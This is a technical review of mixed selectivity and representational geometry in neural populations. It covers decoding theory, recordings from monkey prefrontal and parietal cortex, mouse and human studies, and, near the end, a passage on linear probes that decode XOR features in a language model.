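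*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes units like these as points in a space whose axes are selectivity for colour, shape and their XOR. Pure units lie on the colour or shape axis, and linear mixed units lie in the plane containing both axes. Random mixing scatters units in all directions, so the population spans all three dimensions. The scatter is essential because a thousand copies of one conjunctive unit reduce noise but add only one dimension. Fusi and colleagues therefore list diversity as a requirement alongside nonlinear mixing.

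The nonlinearity may also act before the cell body, in the branches that receive a neuron's input, called dendrites. In the model networks of *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, random connections produce selectivity for combinations of three or four inputs if the dendrites are strongly nonlinear. Engineers have also used nonlinear mixing in echo state networks and liquid state machines, which are recurrent networks with fixed random connections. Support vector machines with nonlinear kernels, a standard classification method, achieve the effect of a very large mixing layer without computing each unit.

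Random mixing that separates similar inputs also separates noisy versions of the same input. For example, the squared distance between two input vectors of equal length that are 26 degrees apart is 10% of the squared distance between perpendicular vectors of that length. In a large layer of random step units where half the units respond to any one input, the number of units that respond to only one of the two inputs is 29% of the number for perpendicular inputs. This rises to 35% if a tenth of the units respond to any one input, and to 46% if a hundredth do. Sparser responses therefore exaggerate small differences more. This helps if one input is a red square and the other is a slightly different object that needs a different response, but it hurts if both are red squares and the difference is noise.

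Barak, Rigotti and Fusi analysed this trade-off between discrimination and generalisation in 2013. They found that the best sparseness depends on the task, but in all the realistic cases they considered, it was close to the level at which each unit responds to 10% of inputs. The same trade-off applies to the fruit fly's mushroom body, a brain structure for learning about odours. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers an extreme code in which each odour activates just one of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells. The fly could then distinguish at most 2,000 odours, and would miss one whenever its cell failed to respond. Computational studies also suggest that responses vary more between trials when fewer than 10% of the cells respond. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours is also useful, because natural odours are mixtures and a fly should often treat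 similar mixtures alike. Generalising to a condition absent from training is a related but harder problem for a random code.

### Decoding errors at equal cost

Nonlinear mixing can be useful even if the animal never needs XOR. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares how often an ideal decoder mistakes one stimulus for another under codes that use the same amount of activity. It measures activity as the sum of squared firing rates, and the main result is the same with the plain sum of spikes.

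A pure code for coloured shapes has one neuron each for red, green, circle and square, so every object activates two neurons. A mixed code has one neuron for each of the four objects, so every object activates one. If the sum of squared rates is $V$ in both codes, each active neuron fires at $\sqrt{V/2}$ in the pure code and $\sqrt V$ in the mixed code. The squared distance between a red square and a green square is then $V$ in the pure code and $2V$ in the mixed code. The squared distance between a red square and a green circle is $2V$ in both. For the same $V$, the mixed code therefore separates the most easily confused objects, those that share a feature, as far as those that share none.

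In general, a stimulus has $K$ variables with $n$ values each, and a code of order $O$ has one neuron for every combination of values of every $O$ variables. The squared distance between the closest stimuli, divided by the activity, is $2O/K$, so it grows in proportion to the order. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each neuron, the error rate is approximately

$$P_E\approx N_O\,Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt V}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{O}{2K}}\right),$$

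where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $N_O$ is the number of stimuli at the smallest distance. This number is $K(n-1)$ for $O<K$ and $n^K-1$ for $O=K$. The fully mixed code has more neighbours to confuse, but $Q$ falls so steeply that the extra distance usually matters more. For coloured shapes with $\sqrt V=5\sigma$, the pure code makes errors on about 1.2% of trials and the mixed code on 0.06%. Someone who wants only the colour also does better with the mixed code, with errors on 0.04% of trials instead of 0.6%. With less noise, the simulated pure codes made several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code.

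The main drawback of mixing is the number of neurons it requires. A code in which each neuron mixes $O$ of $K$ variables, each with $n$ values, needs $\binom{K}{O}n^O$ neurons. For six variables with ten values each, that is 60 neurons in a pure code ($O=1$), 1,500 when neurons mix pairs and a million when they mix all six. When Johnston and colleagues counted the energy needed to keep neurons alive as well as the energy used for spikes, mixed codes still outperformed pure ones over a wide range of total energy, including a rough estimate for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. However, the best $O$ was often intermediate, and it fell as the number of values per variable increased.

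The error rate also doesn't reflect the size of the errors. In a fully mixed code, all stimuli are equally far apart, so an orientation of 90 degrees is as likely to be mistaken for 180 degrees as for 100. At low energy, pure and partly mixed codes therefore have a smaller average squared error. If each neuron responds to a range of neighbouring values, errors become more frequent but smaller.

The advantage of strong mixing also depends on having a neuron for every combination. Earlier studies of random mixing used a fixed number of neurons, and each neuron responded when a weighted sum of its inputs crossed a threshold. In those networks, the number of dimensions peaked at a fairly low order of mixing, so less mixing was best.

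Johnston and colleagues looked for mixing in a task where it has no obvious computational use. Monkeys sorted moving patterns into two categories and, on some trials, made an eye movement unrelated to the category. Of 61 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, 31 responded to at least one combination of category and eye movement. This fits the idea that mixing makes codes more reliable, but it is weak evidence that mixing exists for that reason, since random connections would produce some mixing anyway.

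### Mixing that makes stimuli harder to recover

Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, reach the apparently opposite conclusion that mixing makes stimuli harder to estimate. In many visual areas, the response to a pair of stimuli, such as two patterns moving in different directions, is close to a weighted average of the responses to each alone. In their model, half of the neurons give weight $w$ to the first stimulus and $1-w$ to the second, and the other half do the reverse. The total response across the population is the same for every $w$, but the accuracy of the best possible estimates drops as $w$ goes from 1 (no mixing) to 0.5 (equal mixing). For similar stimuli, the loss can reach several orders of magnitude. Even for very different stimuli, equal mixing reduced accuracy more than halving the neurons' firing rates or doubling the variance of their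 noise.

A version with two neurons shows why. The first neuron's response, $r_1$, is $w$ times the first stimulus, $s_1$, plus $1-w$ times the second stimulus, $s_2$, with some noise added. The second neuron's response, $r_2$, has the two weights the other way round. The sum $r_1+r_2$ always gives $s_1+s_2$ with the same accuracy, but the difference $r_1-r_2$ is $(2w-1)(s_1-s_2)$ plus noise, so the signal that tells the stimuli apart shrinks as mixing increases. If the noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the best unbiased estimate of $s_1$ is

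$$\sigma^2\,\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{(2w-1)^2}.$$

This is $\sigma^2$ without mixing, $1.9\sigma^2$ at $w=0.8$ and $13\sigma^2$ at $w=0.6$. At $w=0.5$ the two neurons have the same mean response, so nothing can recover the individual stimuli.

Both results follow from how mixing changes the distances between activity vectors. If each stimulus has two possible values, the mean responses of these two neurons form the corners of a parallelogram, as they do for any linear mixing. At $w=1$ it is a square. As $w$ approaches 0.5, its sides turn towards each other until it collapses into a line, and red on the left with green on the right produces the same activity vector as the reverse. Johnston and colleagues' conjunctive neurons would produce different vectors for these two arrangements, because each arrangement has its own neuron.

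The harm from mixing depends mostly on whether a change in one stimulus affects the population in nearly the same way as a change in the other. Nonlinear mixing can cause severe losses too, as Orhan and Ma found when they tested a rule in which neurons raise their responses to the two stimuli to a power before averaging them. Linear mixing can keep the effects of the two stimuli completely distinct if some weights are negative. For example, if one neuron responds to $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and the other to $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$, both stimuli are as easy to recover as without mixing. Random mixing with positive and negative weights also comes close to the best possible accuracy in large populations. If the weights can only be positive, varying them between neurons helps, but adding stimuli makes the problem worse because each neuron is less likely to respond mainly to one of them.

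Orhan and Ma suggest that the brain may tolerate averaging because averaging is a by-product of other computations, such as recognising an object regardless of its position. They also point out that their measure of accuracy assumes that later neurons need information about each individual stimulus. If those neurons need only a weighted average of the two stimuli, a population that already computes that average is ideal.

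## What recordings from cortex show about mixed selectivity

### A memory task with 24 conditions

Some of the strongest evidence that the cortex mixes variables in diverse, nonlinear ways comes from recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkeys saw two different objects in sequence, with a delay after each, and had to remember both and their order. In a recognition task, they then watched another sequence and let go of a bar if it matched. In a recall task, they saw three objects at once and had to look at the two from the sequence in their original order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100–150 trials. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave $4\times3\times2=24$ conditions.

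Many neurons responded to combinations of object, order and task. One neuron fired when object C came first, and fired more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

The researchers removed each neuron's main effect of task, which they call classical selectivity. They did this by adding noise that made the neuron's average firing rates in the two tasks equal but preserved the differences between individual conditions. Before this step, a linear decoder identified the task with almost 100% accuracy. Afterwards, its accuracy was at chance early in the trial but rose towards the original level as the monkeys saw more objects. Removing classical selectivity for either object gave similar results.

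Arithmetic explains the climb in decoding accuracy. If every neuron has the same average activity in both tasks, so does any weighted sum of the neurons, and a linear decoder cannot get every condition right. Before the first object there are only two conditions, one per task, so equal averages leave nothing to decode. With one object in memory there are eight conditions, and a decoder can get up to seven right by putting three recall conditions just above its threshold and the fourth far below it. With 24 conditions it can get up to 23 right. The altered neurons still carry information about the task in their interactions.

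The researchers estimated dimensionality as the base-2 logarithm of the number of separable dichotomies, judging separability by how well linear decoders performed on held-out trials. In the delay after the second object, the estimate approached its maximum of 24, or about 16.8 million dichotomies, as the number of neurons grew. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, it stayed below 8, or fewer than 256 separable dichotomies. Below its maximum, however, this logarithm does not equal the number of dimensions. For example, it is 6.7 for the corners of a cube, which span three dimensions.

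The estimates for large populations required more neurons than the 237 recorded. The researchers made additional neurons by relabelling the objects, so that a copy might respond to objects B, D, A and C as the original neuron did to A, B, C and D. Four objects have 24 possible orders, so relabelling can turn 237 neurons into 5,688. It cannot make a pure neuron mixed, and the researchers checked that it did not add artificial dimensions. But the method assumes that the cortex contains neurons with all these permuted preferences, which seems plausible for arbitrary objects but is hard to verify. The analysis also combined neurons from different sessions as if they had been active together.

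A population in which each neuron responds to just one of the 24 conditions would reach the same maximum dimensionality. The researchers ruled out this explanation because the neurons typically responded in many conditions and the most selective ones contributed little to the dimensionality.

They then compared correct trials with errors. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task, so the comparison used the 12 recall conditions and the 121 neurons with enough error trials. Estimated dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on errors. A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects equally well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each neuron's response removed the gap in dimensionality, but subtracting the linear part did not.

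The weakening of nonlinear mixing on error trials ties it to behaviour more closely than decoding alone would, but this is still a correlation. The researchers suggest that on these trials, influences unrelated to the task also affect the neurons' responses and make the nonlinear part less consistent. If so, a lapse of attention could both weaken the nonlinear mixing and cause the error, without the weaker mixing causing the error.

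### Weaker interactions in a spatial task

Dang and colleagues found much less nonlinear mixing in two monkeys that compared locations. The animals saw a white square and, three seconds later, another one. They had to keep their eyes still if the second square was in the same place as the first, and look at it if it was in a different place. A neuron counted as nonlinear if its preference among locations depended on whether the square was the first or a matching second one. This was true of 8.7% of 404 prefrontal neurons and 4.4% of 654 parietal neurons. Overall responsiveness explains part of this difference. In samples matched to the stronger selectivity of the prefrontal neurons, the shares were 8.6% and 6.6%.

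Testing neurons one at a time can miss a useful population code. If 100 neurons each have an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations of their noise, few will pass a test with a handful of trials per condition. But if their noise is independent, the best weighted sum of all 100 separates the conditions by 3 standard deviations. Averaging the test statistic, $F$, across all neurons can help detect such weak interactions. $F$ compares the variance due to the interaction with the variance due to noise, and is about 1 when there is no interaction. It averaged 1.04 in the prefrontal cortex and 0.88 in the parietal cortex, so there is little sign of weak interactions spread over many neurons either.

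Dang and colleagues also found no difference between correct and error trials. In the prefrontal cortex, the average $F$ for the interaction was 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. But values this close to 1 mean that there was hardly any interaction even on correct trials, and Dang and colleagues acknowledge that it was too rare for a further decline to be visible. We can therefore conclude little from this result about whether the collapse on error trials in the object-sequence experiment would generalise to tasks with strong mixing.

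The choice of variables probably explains part of the contrast. Whether two squares match depends on the combination of their locations, but the test left out nonmatching trials and did not measure this interaction. In *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions*, Zhou, Rosen and colleagues (2021) studied monkeys that judged whether two successive stimuli belonged to the same category. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex integrated the visible stimulus with the remembered one more nonlinearly than neurons in the lateral intraparietal area did. In Dang and colleagues' data, the share of nonlinear prefrontal neurons rose to 11.5% when they compared location preferences during the first square with those during the delay, but it was near chance for location and reward.

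The interactions also grew within a session. Nonmatching squares appeared in the same place all day, and the monkeys' overall performance improved as that location became familiar. Over the same period, the average $F$ in the prefrontal cortex rose from 0.99 to 1.15, mainly because neurons became more selective for the location of the second square. In the parietal cortex, the average rose less, from 0.96 to 1.02.

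*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (Mouille, Gaillard and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in attention and eye movements. Two monkeys did two attention tasks and one memory task in the same session. Part of the activity encoded the task separately from the location of the stimulus, and another part encoded an interaction between the two. Most of the analysis pooled spikes from several neurons near each recording contact, but pooling purely selective neurons cannot create an interaction. A more serious concern is that the memory task always came last, so slow changes during a session could contribute to its differences from the other two.

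### Interactions in human fMRI

Taylor and Xu looked for the same kind of interaction without electrodes, in 13 people who viewed pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses, cats and chairs. In one task, participants pressed a button when the same picture appeared twice in a row. In the other, they pressed it when a picture did not belong with the rest of its block. Taylor and Xu discarded blocks that contained a target, so the remaining blocks looked the same in both tasks.

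Their method subtracts, for example, the activity pattern for houses from the pattern for faces, once for each task. If every voxel simply added the effects of category and task, the two differences would be equal apart from noise, so a classifier that can identify the task from the difference has detected an interaction. This test is more direct than checking whether a category decoder trained in one task fails in the other, because that decoder can fail even when responses are additive, if the directions for category and task are not perpendicular.

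The classifier succeeded in a ventral visual region that responds to objects and in several regions along the intraparietal sulcus. The effect was most robust in the superior intraparietal sulcus, where it was significant in eight of the 13 people individually. It was not significant in the early visual areas taken together. The interaction was absent from most of the regions tested, and where it was present, it was much weaker than the information about category. The study did not cover the prefrontal cortex, so its results cannot be compared directly with the monkey recordings.

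The effect may be weak because each voxel averages over many neurons. Suppose one neuron fires at 10 spikes per second for faces in the first task and houses in the second, and at 2 otherwise, while its neighbour does the reverse. Both have pure interactions, but their average is 6 in every condition. If 10,000 neurons have independent interactions with an expected value of zero, the interaction in their mean response is only about a hundredth the size of a typical neuron's. Random mixing of the kind that gives a population many dimensions would therefore be almost undetectable with fMRI. The interactions that Taylor and Xu detected suggest that neurons with similar combinations of preferences lie close together. A region without a detectable effect could still contain many nonlinear neurons.

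A voxel could also show an interaction even if its neurons respond additively, because fMRI measures blood oxygen, not spikes, and the relationship between the two may be nonlinear. Taylor and Xu consider this unlikely because some areas, including the visual area V3, carried information about both category and task without a significant interaction. V3 is not a decisive example, since six participants individually had significant interactions there.

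Changing the task also altered which categories had similar activity patterns in the upper intraparietal regions. In the ventral regions, the similarities stayed the same, as if the whole arrangement of categories had shifted or rotated.

### How learning reduces dimensionality

The monkeys in the object-sequence experiment were already trained when the recordings began. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* follows two monkeys from their first session with a new rule. A blue or green stimulus appeared, then a square or a diamond, and the XOR of colour and shape determined whether a reward followed. For example, blue then a square led to a reward, as did green then a diamond. The animals only had to keep looking at a fixation point. They looked away early more often when no reward was coming, which showed that they were learning the rule.

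The experiment used 376 neurons, divided across four stages of learning. At first, the neurons' selectivities for colour, shape and their XOR were distributed much as random mixing would produce, and a linear decoder could read all three. By the last stage, decoding accuracy had fallen for colour and shape but had not changed for XOR. Shape width, which never mattered for the reward, also became harder to decode. Average accuracy over all 35 balanced dichotomies of colour, shape and width fell. The direction of greatest variation between conditions accounted for 47% of that variation early in learning and 58% late.

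This decline in dimensionality did not make the neurons additive. The late recordings came to resemble an idealised population in which neurons respond only to the XOR of colour and shape. These responses consist entirely of interaction, but they lack diversity across neurons. More neurons can have interactions even as the population uses fewer dimensions, which helps to reconcile this result with Dang and colleagues' report that nonlinear mixing emerged after training in an earlier experiment from their laboratory.

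The link with reward is also a weakness, since the stable XOR signal might reflect expectation of a reward or preparation for it. A later experiment with the same animals avoids this problem. It introduced two new colours, pink and khaki, which followed the same rules as blue and green. In each pair, one colour meant that squares led to a reward and the other meant that diamonds did. The main analysis used activity from before the shape appeared, when the only useful information was which rule the colour signalled and the animals could not yet know whether a reward was coming.

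Decoding of the rule stayed stable with learning, while decoding of whether the colour was old or new got worse. The neurons also began to respond similarly to the two pairs of colours. Early on, a neuron's preference between the two rules for the old colours did not predict its preference for the new ones (a correlation of $-0.15$, not significant), but by the last stage the correlation was 0.37. A decoder trained on one pair and tested on the other also improved, and eventually did about as well as one trained and tested on the same pair. The XOR signal transferred between the pairs from the start, perhaps because the shapes were the same.

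Even with a familiar rule, the population reached the simpler code in stages. In the earliest sessions, neurons responded strongly to whether a colour was new. Selectivities across the population then became close to randomly mixed, and later concentrated on the rule. The researchers moved the electrodes before each session to find new cells, so all these comparisons show changes in the population, not in individual neurons.

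A reanalysis of older recordings from four other monkeys found a similar shift after they learned to judge whether two shapes matched. This task also amounts to XOR, but the monkeys could earn a reward with either answer, so the signal for a match was not a signal for reward.

Both results about dimensionality can hold, because the tasks make different demands. The recall task requires a different sequence of eye movements for each ordered pair of objects, so a population that merges conditions will cause mistakes. The XOR task has only two outcomes, so a single axis is enough. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* suggests that training may also explain the difference. Its monkeys were given the whole task on the first day, whereas many other experiments teach a task in parts or make the same information relevant in some blocks and irrelevant in others, which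 may lead neurons to keep encoding that information. Varying these factors in the same animals could separate the explanations.

### Do neurons form functional types?

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the neurons in an area fall into groups with distinct response profiles or vary continuously, which is a separate question from whether they mix variables. Neurons that each respond to just one of the four coloured shapes form four sharp categories, yet they make every dichotomy separable. If each neuron instead adds up colour and shape with its own random weights, there are no categories, but the four activity vectors still lie in a plane. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, treat mixed selectivity as possible with or without categories.

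The case against sorting neurons into categories started with recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of rats. In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded neurons during decisions that drew on more than one sense. They tested whether the neurons fell into categories and found that they did not. Their published data come from five rats. Activity occupied different dimensions while the animals were deciding and while they were moving. Raposo and colleagues take this as evidence that a single network serves both purposes and that other areas read its activity differently depending on the animal's current needs.

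Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) reach the opposite conclusion for the frontal cortex in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*. Their most specific evidence comes from neurons that connect the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value, to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives their output. These neurons carried a sustained signal for one variable, the overall value of an option. Hirokawa and colleagues propose that frontal neurons represent features relevant to their area's function and send this information selectively to other regions.

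Results like these depend on how one looks for groups. A clustering algorithm can divide neurons into clusters even when their responses form no distinct groups, so finding clusters doesn't prove that such groups exist. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, therefore cluster the neurons twice, once by their responses alone and once by the variables they might encode, and measure how much the two groupings agree beyond chance. By this test, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys making economic choices form categories.

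Noise can instead hide real clusters. If two equally large groups of neurons differ in selectivity by 4 spikes per second, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 or more, the distribution of measured selectivities has a single peak. Finding no clusters is therefore stronger evidence that none exist when there are many trials and any groups would have to be far apart.

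*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Posani, Wang and colleagues, makes the widest comparison so far, covering 43 cortical regions and more than 14,000 units in mice doing the same task. It uses public data from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many laboratories. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, when each area was analysed separately, response profiles formed clusters only in the primary sensory areas. Clusters also appeared when the analysis compared neurons from different areas. A study that pools neighbouring areas could therefore find groups that reflect where the neurons are, even if no single area contains distinct types.

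Posani and colleagues also found that shattering dimensionality was close to its maximum in every region, including the primary sensory areas where neurons did form clusters. Categories and linear separability can thus coexist in real recordings. Shattering dimensionality is an average over dichotomies, so a high value does not prove that every dichotomy was separable. An essay in The Transmitter argues that activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and low-dimensional by another, and notes that the motor cortex appears to use more dimensions when animals make a wider range of movements.

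The mouse survey found no clusters outside the primary sensory areas, so a simple division between frontal and parietal cortex does not explain the dispute. Species and task may matter more. An animal that chooses between rewards has a reason to represent value as a single quantity, but it may not have one in other tasks. The studies also sampled neurons differently. Hirokawa and colleagues identified one group by where its neurons send their output, and a survey of all the neurons in an area could miss a small group of this kind. The choice of variables also matters because a neuron that encodes value can look mixed if the analysis includes only the size and probability of the reward.

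Some conclusions do not depend on how specialised individual neurons are. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex is Agnostic*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from mice, having first assigned one variable to each neuron. They refitted the responses with a method that allows each neuron a small number of variables instead of only one, and the differences between layers of the cortex remained. It is still unknown whether the same neurons would look more specialised in one task than in another. The group that conducted the mouse survey would like to test this next, according to the Zuckerman Institute at Columbia University.

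## Why a variable that can be decoded may still be hard to name

### Thirty-five splits of eight conditions

A population that makes every dichotomy linearly separable also makes the meaningless ones separable. If the coloured shapes can also be small or large, there are eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways.

| Kind of split | Example of one group | Number |
|---|---|---|
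| One variable | Red objects | 3 |
| XOR of two variables | Red or square, but not both | 3 |
| Parity of all three | An odd number of the properties red, square and large | 1 |
| Majority vote | At least two of red, square and large | 4 |
| Switch | Large objects that are red and small objects that are square | 12 |
| Exception | Red objects, but with red and green swapped for large squares | 12 |

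The last three kinds make up 28 splits, and hardly any of them has a name an experimenter would think of. If a linear decoder can read all 35, its success with colour does not distinguish colour from "large and red or small and square". More trials do not help, because they only make it more certain that all 35 can be decoded.

A split can also look decodable when the network encodes something else. Each of the 28 splits agrees with at least one of the three variables in six of the eight conditions. A decoder can therefore reach 75% accuracy on "at least two of red, square and large" from a population that encodes only colour, and someone who tested only that split might conclude that the network represents it.

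### Training on some conditions and testing on others

One way to check whether colour is special is to train a colour decoder on circles only and test it on squares, which is called cross-condition generalisation. The decoder succeeds only if going from green to red changes the activity in a similar way for both shapes. In ordinary held-out testing, the test trials are new but their conditions are not, so a decoder can succeed by learning the activity pattern for each condition.

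Let colour $c'$ and shape $s'$ be $-1$ or $+1$, with red and square as $+1$, and take three units with responses

$$r_1=c',\qquad r_2=s',\qquad r_3=h\,c's'.$$

The number $h$ sets the strength of the interaction. The activity vectors are $(-1,-1,h)$ for green circles and $(1,-1,-h)$ for red circles. The best boundary between these two points uses the weighted sum $r_1-h\,r_3$ with a threshold of 0. This sum is $1-h^2$ for red squares and $-(1-h^2)$ for green squares, so the decoder identifies the colours of squares correctly if $h$ is below 1 but swaps them if $h$ is above 1.

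The table adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each unit.

| $h$ | Colour, trained on all conditions | Colour, trained on circles and tested on squares | XOR, read from unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 91% | 84% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |

An ordinary colour decoder scores the same in every row, so its score does not distinguish these codes. Strengthening the interaction makes XOR easier to decode but makes the colour decoder generalise less well, which is the usual trade-off between separability and generalisation. But at $h=0.5$, every dichotomy is separable and the colour decoder still generalises well.

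A cross-condition score far below 50% means that the coding direction has reversed. The simulations in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* include a population that encodes only the XOR of colour and shape. XOR generalises perfectly there, while colour scores below chance. This is because a colour decoder trained on circles can only pick up XOR, whose relationship to colour reverses for squares. In the same simulations, random mixing made every variable decodable but left all of them at chance when tested across conditions. A variable that generalises can therefore still lack a short name, as the XOR does here.

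*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* also reports a reversal. A decoder trained to classify a person's own position on a screen as left or right scored 0.73 when applied to activity related to the position of the prey the person was chasing. It scored 0.32, significantly below 0.5, for the prey the person had not chosen.

The parallelism score measures the geometry directly, without training a decoder. In our example, the direction from green to red is $(2,0,-2h)$ for circles and $(2,0,2h)$ for squares. The cosine of the angle between them is

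$$\frac{1-h^2}{1+h^2},$$

which is 1 for parallel directions, 0.6 at $h=0.5$ and 0 at $h=1$. With eight conditions, a balanced split gives four such directions, one for each pair of conditions from opposite groups. The score is their average cosine, using whichever of the 24 possible pairings gives the highest value.

Parallel directions do not guarantee generalisation. Suppose $r_1=c+2s$ and $r_2=s$, where colour $c$ is again 0 for green and 1 for red, and shape $s$ is 0 for circles and 1 for squares. The direction from green to red is $(1,0)$ for both shapes, so the parallelism score is 1, the maximum. A decoder trained on circles puts its threshold at $r_1=0.5$, but green squares ($r_1=2$) and red squares ($r_1=3$) both lie above it. The decoder therefore labels every square red and scores 50%, although $r_1-2r_2$ recovers colour exactly. It fails because the colour and shape directions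 are only 27 degrees apart, so changing the shape also moves the response along the colour direction. Since these responses contain no interaction between colour and shape, failed generalisation does not prove that there is one.

### Random labels as a control

A control task tests whether a decoder would do as well with labels that mean nothing. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this for language models in 2019. To check a decoder for parts of speech, a researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The decoder can learn these labels only by memorising words. If it predicts them nearly as well as it predicts real parts of speech, its success on the real ones is weak evidence that the model represents grammar.

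Eight conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Colour is one of these splits, and the other 34 serve as control tasks with randomly assigned labels. If a population separates all 35 splits, a decoder scores equally well on colour and the controls. Cross-condition generalisation distinguishes colour from the controls, because a random label for a held-out condition is unrelated to the labels of the training conditions.

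Neuroscientists more often shuffle the labels of individual trials. This destroys the link between activity and condition, so it tests only whether the activity carries any information about the conditions. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) uses a more demanding comparison for cross-condition generalisation. It keeps the conditions distinct but moves each one to a random place in the space of activity vectors. This preserves the total variance between conditions and, apart from a random rotation, the shape of the noise around each condition. Most variables can still be decoded from such a random arrangement, so better generalisation in the recorded activity is evidence that the conditions are arranged in a structured way.

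### Hidden context in monkeys and people

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from two monkeys that had to keep track of a hidden rule. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four patterns and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the patterns earned a drink. After 50–70 trials, the correct response to every pattern switched without warning. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first pattern wrong, but then did better than chance on patterns they had not yet seen since the switch. They had apparently inferred that the whole context had changed.

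Context, reward and action are three binary variables, so the experiment has eight conditions, which can be split evenly into two groups in 35 ways. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. To measure cross-condition generalisation, they trained each decoder on three conditions from each side of a split and tested it on the remaining two. The score is the average over all 16 ways to choose the two test conditions.

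Just before the neurons responded to a new pattern, their activity still reflected the previous trial. Most of the 35 splits could be decoded from this activity in every area, with an average accuracy of 70–75%, but very few generalised. Context and reward generalised in all three areas. Action generalised in the two frontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could decode it there.

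An ordinary decoder read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition generalisation, which tests a decoder on conditions it was not trained on, was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex before the response to the pattern, ordinary decoding of context was also about 90% accurate, but the decoder generalised with about 80% accuracy. Very different arrangements of the conditions can therefore produce the same decoding score.

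The recorded populations were not purely additive. Bernardi and colleagues simulated additive populations by placing the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting the lengths of its sides to match the measured generalisation for context, reward and action. In all 100 simulations for each area, the average decoding accuracy over the 35 splits was lower than in the recordings. The recorded populations resembled the $h=0.5$ row of our table, with enough interaction to separate nearly every split and enough parallel structure for a few variables to generalise.

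On trials where the monkeys made a mistake, generalisation for context fell significantly, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and about 0.07 in each frontal area. Ordinary decoding of context fell by an estimated 0.05–0.07, nearly as much as generalisation in the frontal areas, but these drops were not significant and had error margins about three times as wide. Both measures may well have declined together, so these results do not establish that behaviour depends on the geometry rather than on whether context is decodable.

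One test used a simulated network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as small (up to 4) or large, so the variables it had learned to output were known. A linear decoder applied to its last hidden layer could read all 35 ways of dividing the digits into two groups of four, with an average accuracy of 96%. Only two of these divisions generalised significantly better than in random arrangements, and they were the two the network had learned to output. Ordinary probes would not have singled them out, because the other 33 could also be decoded.

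Hristos Courellis and colleagues later used a similar task with 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. *The shape of our thoughts* describes how the patients learned which of two responses went with each picture and whether a correct answer earned 5 or 25 cents. The correct response and the reward both depended on a hidden context that switched without warning. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas. In sessions where patients successfully inferred the new responses after a switch, the team could decode context across conditions in the hippocampus, but not in the other areas.

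In the monkeys, by contrast, all three recorded areas showed this structure before the response to a new pattern. The difference may be due to species or to practice, since the monkeys had trained extensively before the recordings. But the structure does not require long practice. According to *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, activity patterns in the hippocampus were very similar in people who learned the rules only from verbal instructions and people who learned them by trial and error.

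These are still correlations between geometry and successful inference. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) provide causal evidence that mice need the ventral hippocampus to infer a hidden state, which in their task determined the payoffs of two options. Neurons there also distinguished the two contexts. Showing that inference depends on the geometry as well would require changing the arrangement of the activity vectors while keeping context decodable.

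### XOR probes in language models

Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody has a complete list of the variables they might encode. The 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* describes a test with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half contained the word "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". The three binary variables were therefore the name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement was true.

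The XOR of the name and "not" has no obvious use for predicting text, yet linear probes on the layer 14 activity vector at the final full stop decoded it with nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. They did so even after the experimenter split the statements into those with and without "not" and subtracted each group's average activity vector from the vectors in that group. A linear probe cannot decode "not" after this step, so the probes cannot have used it to decode the XOR.

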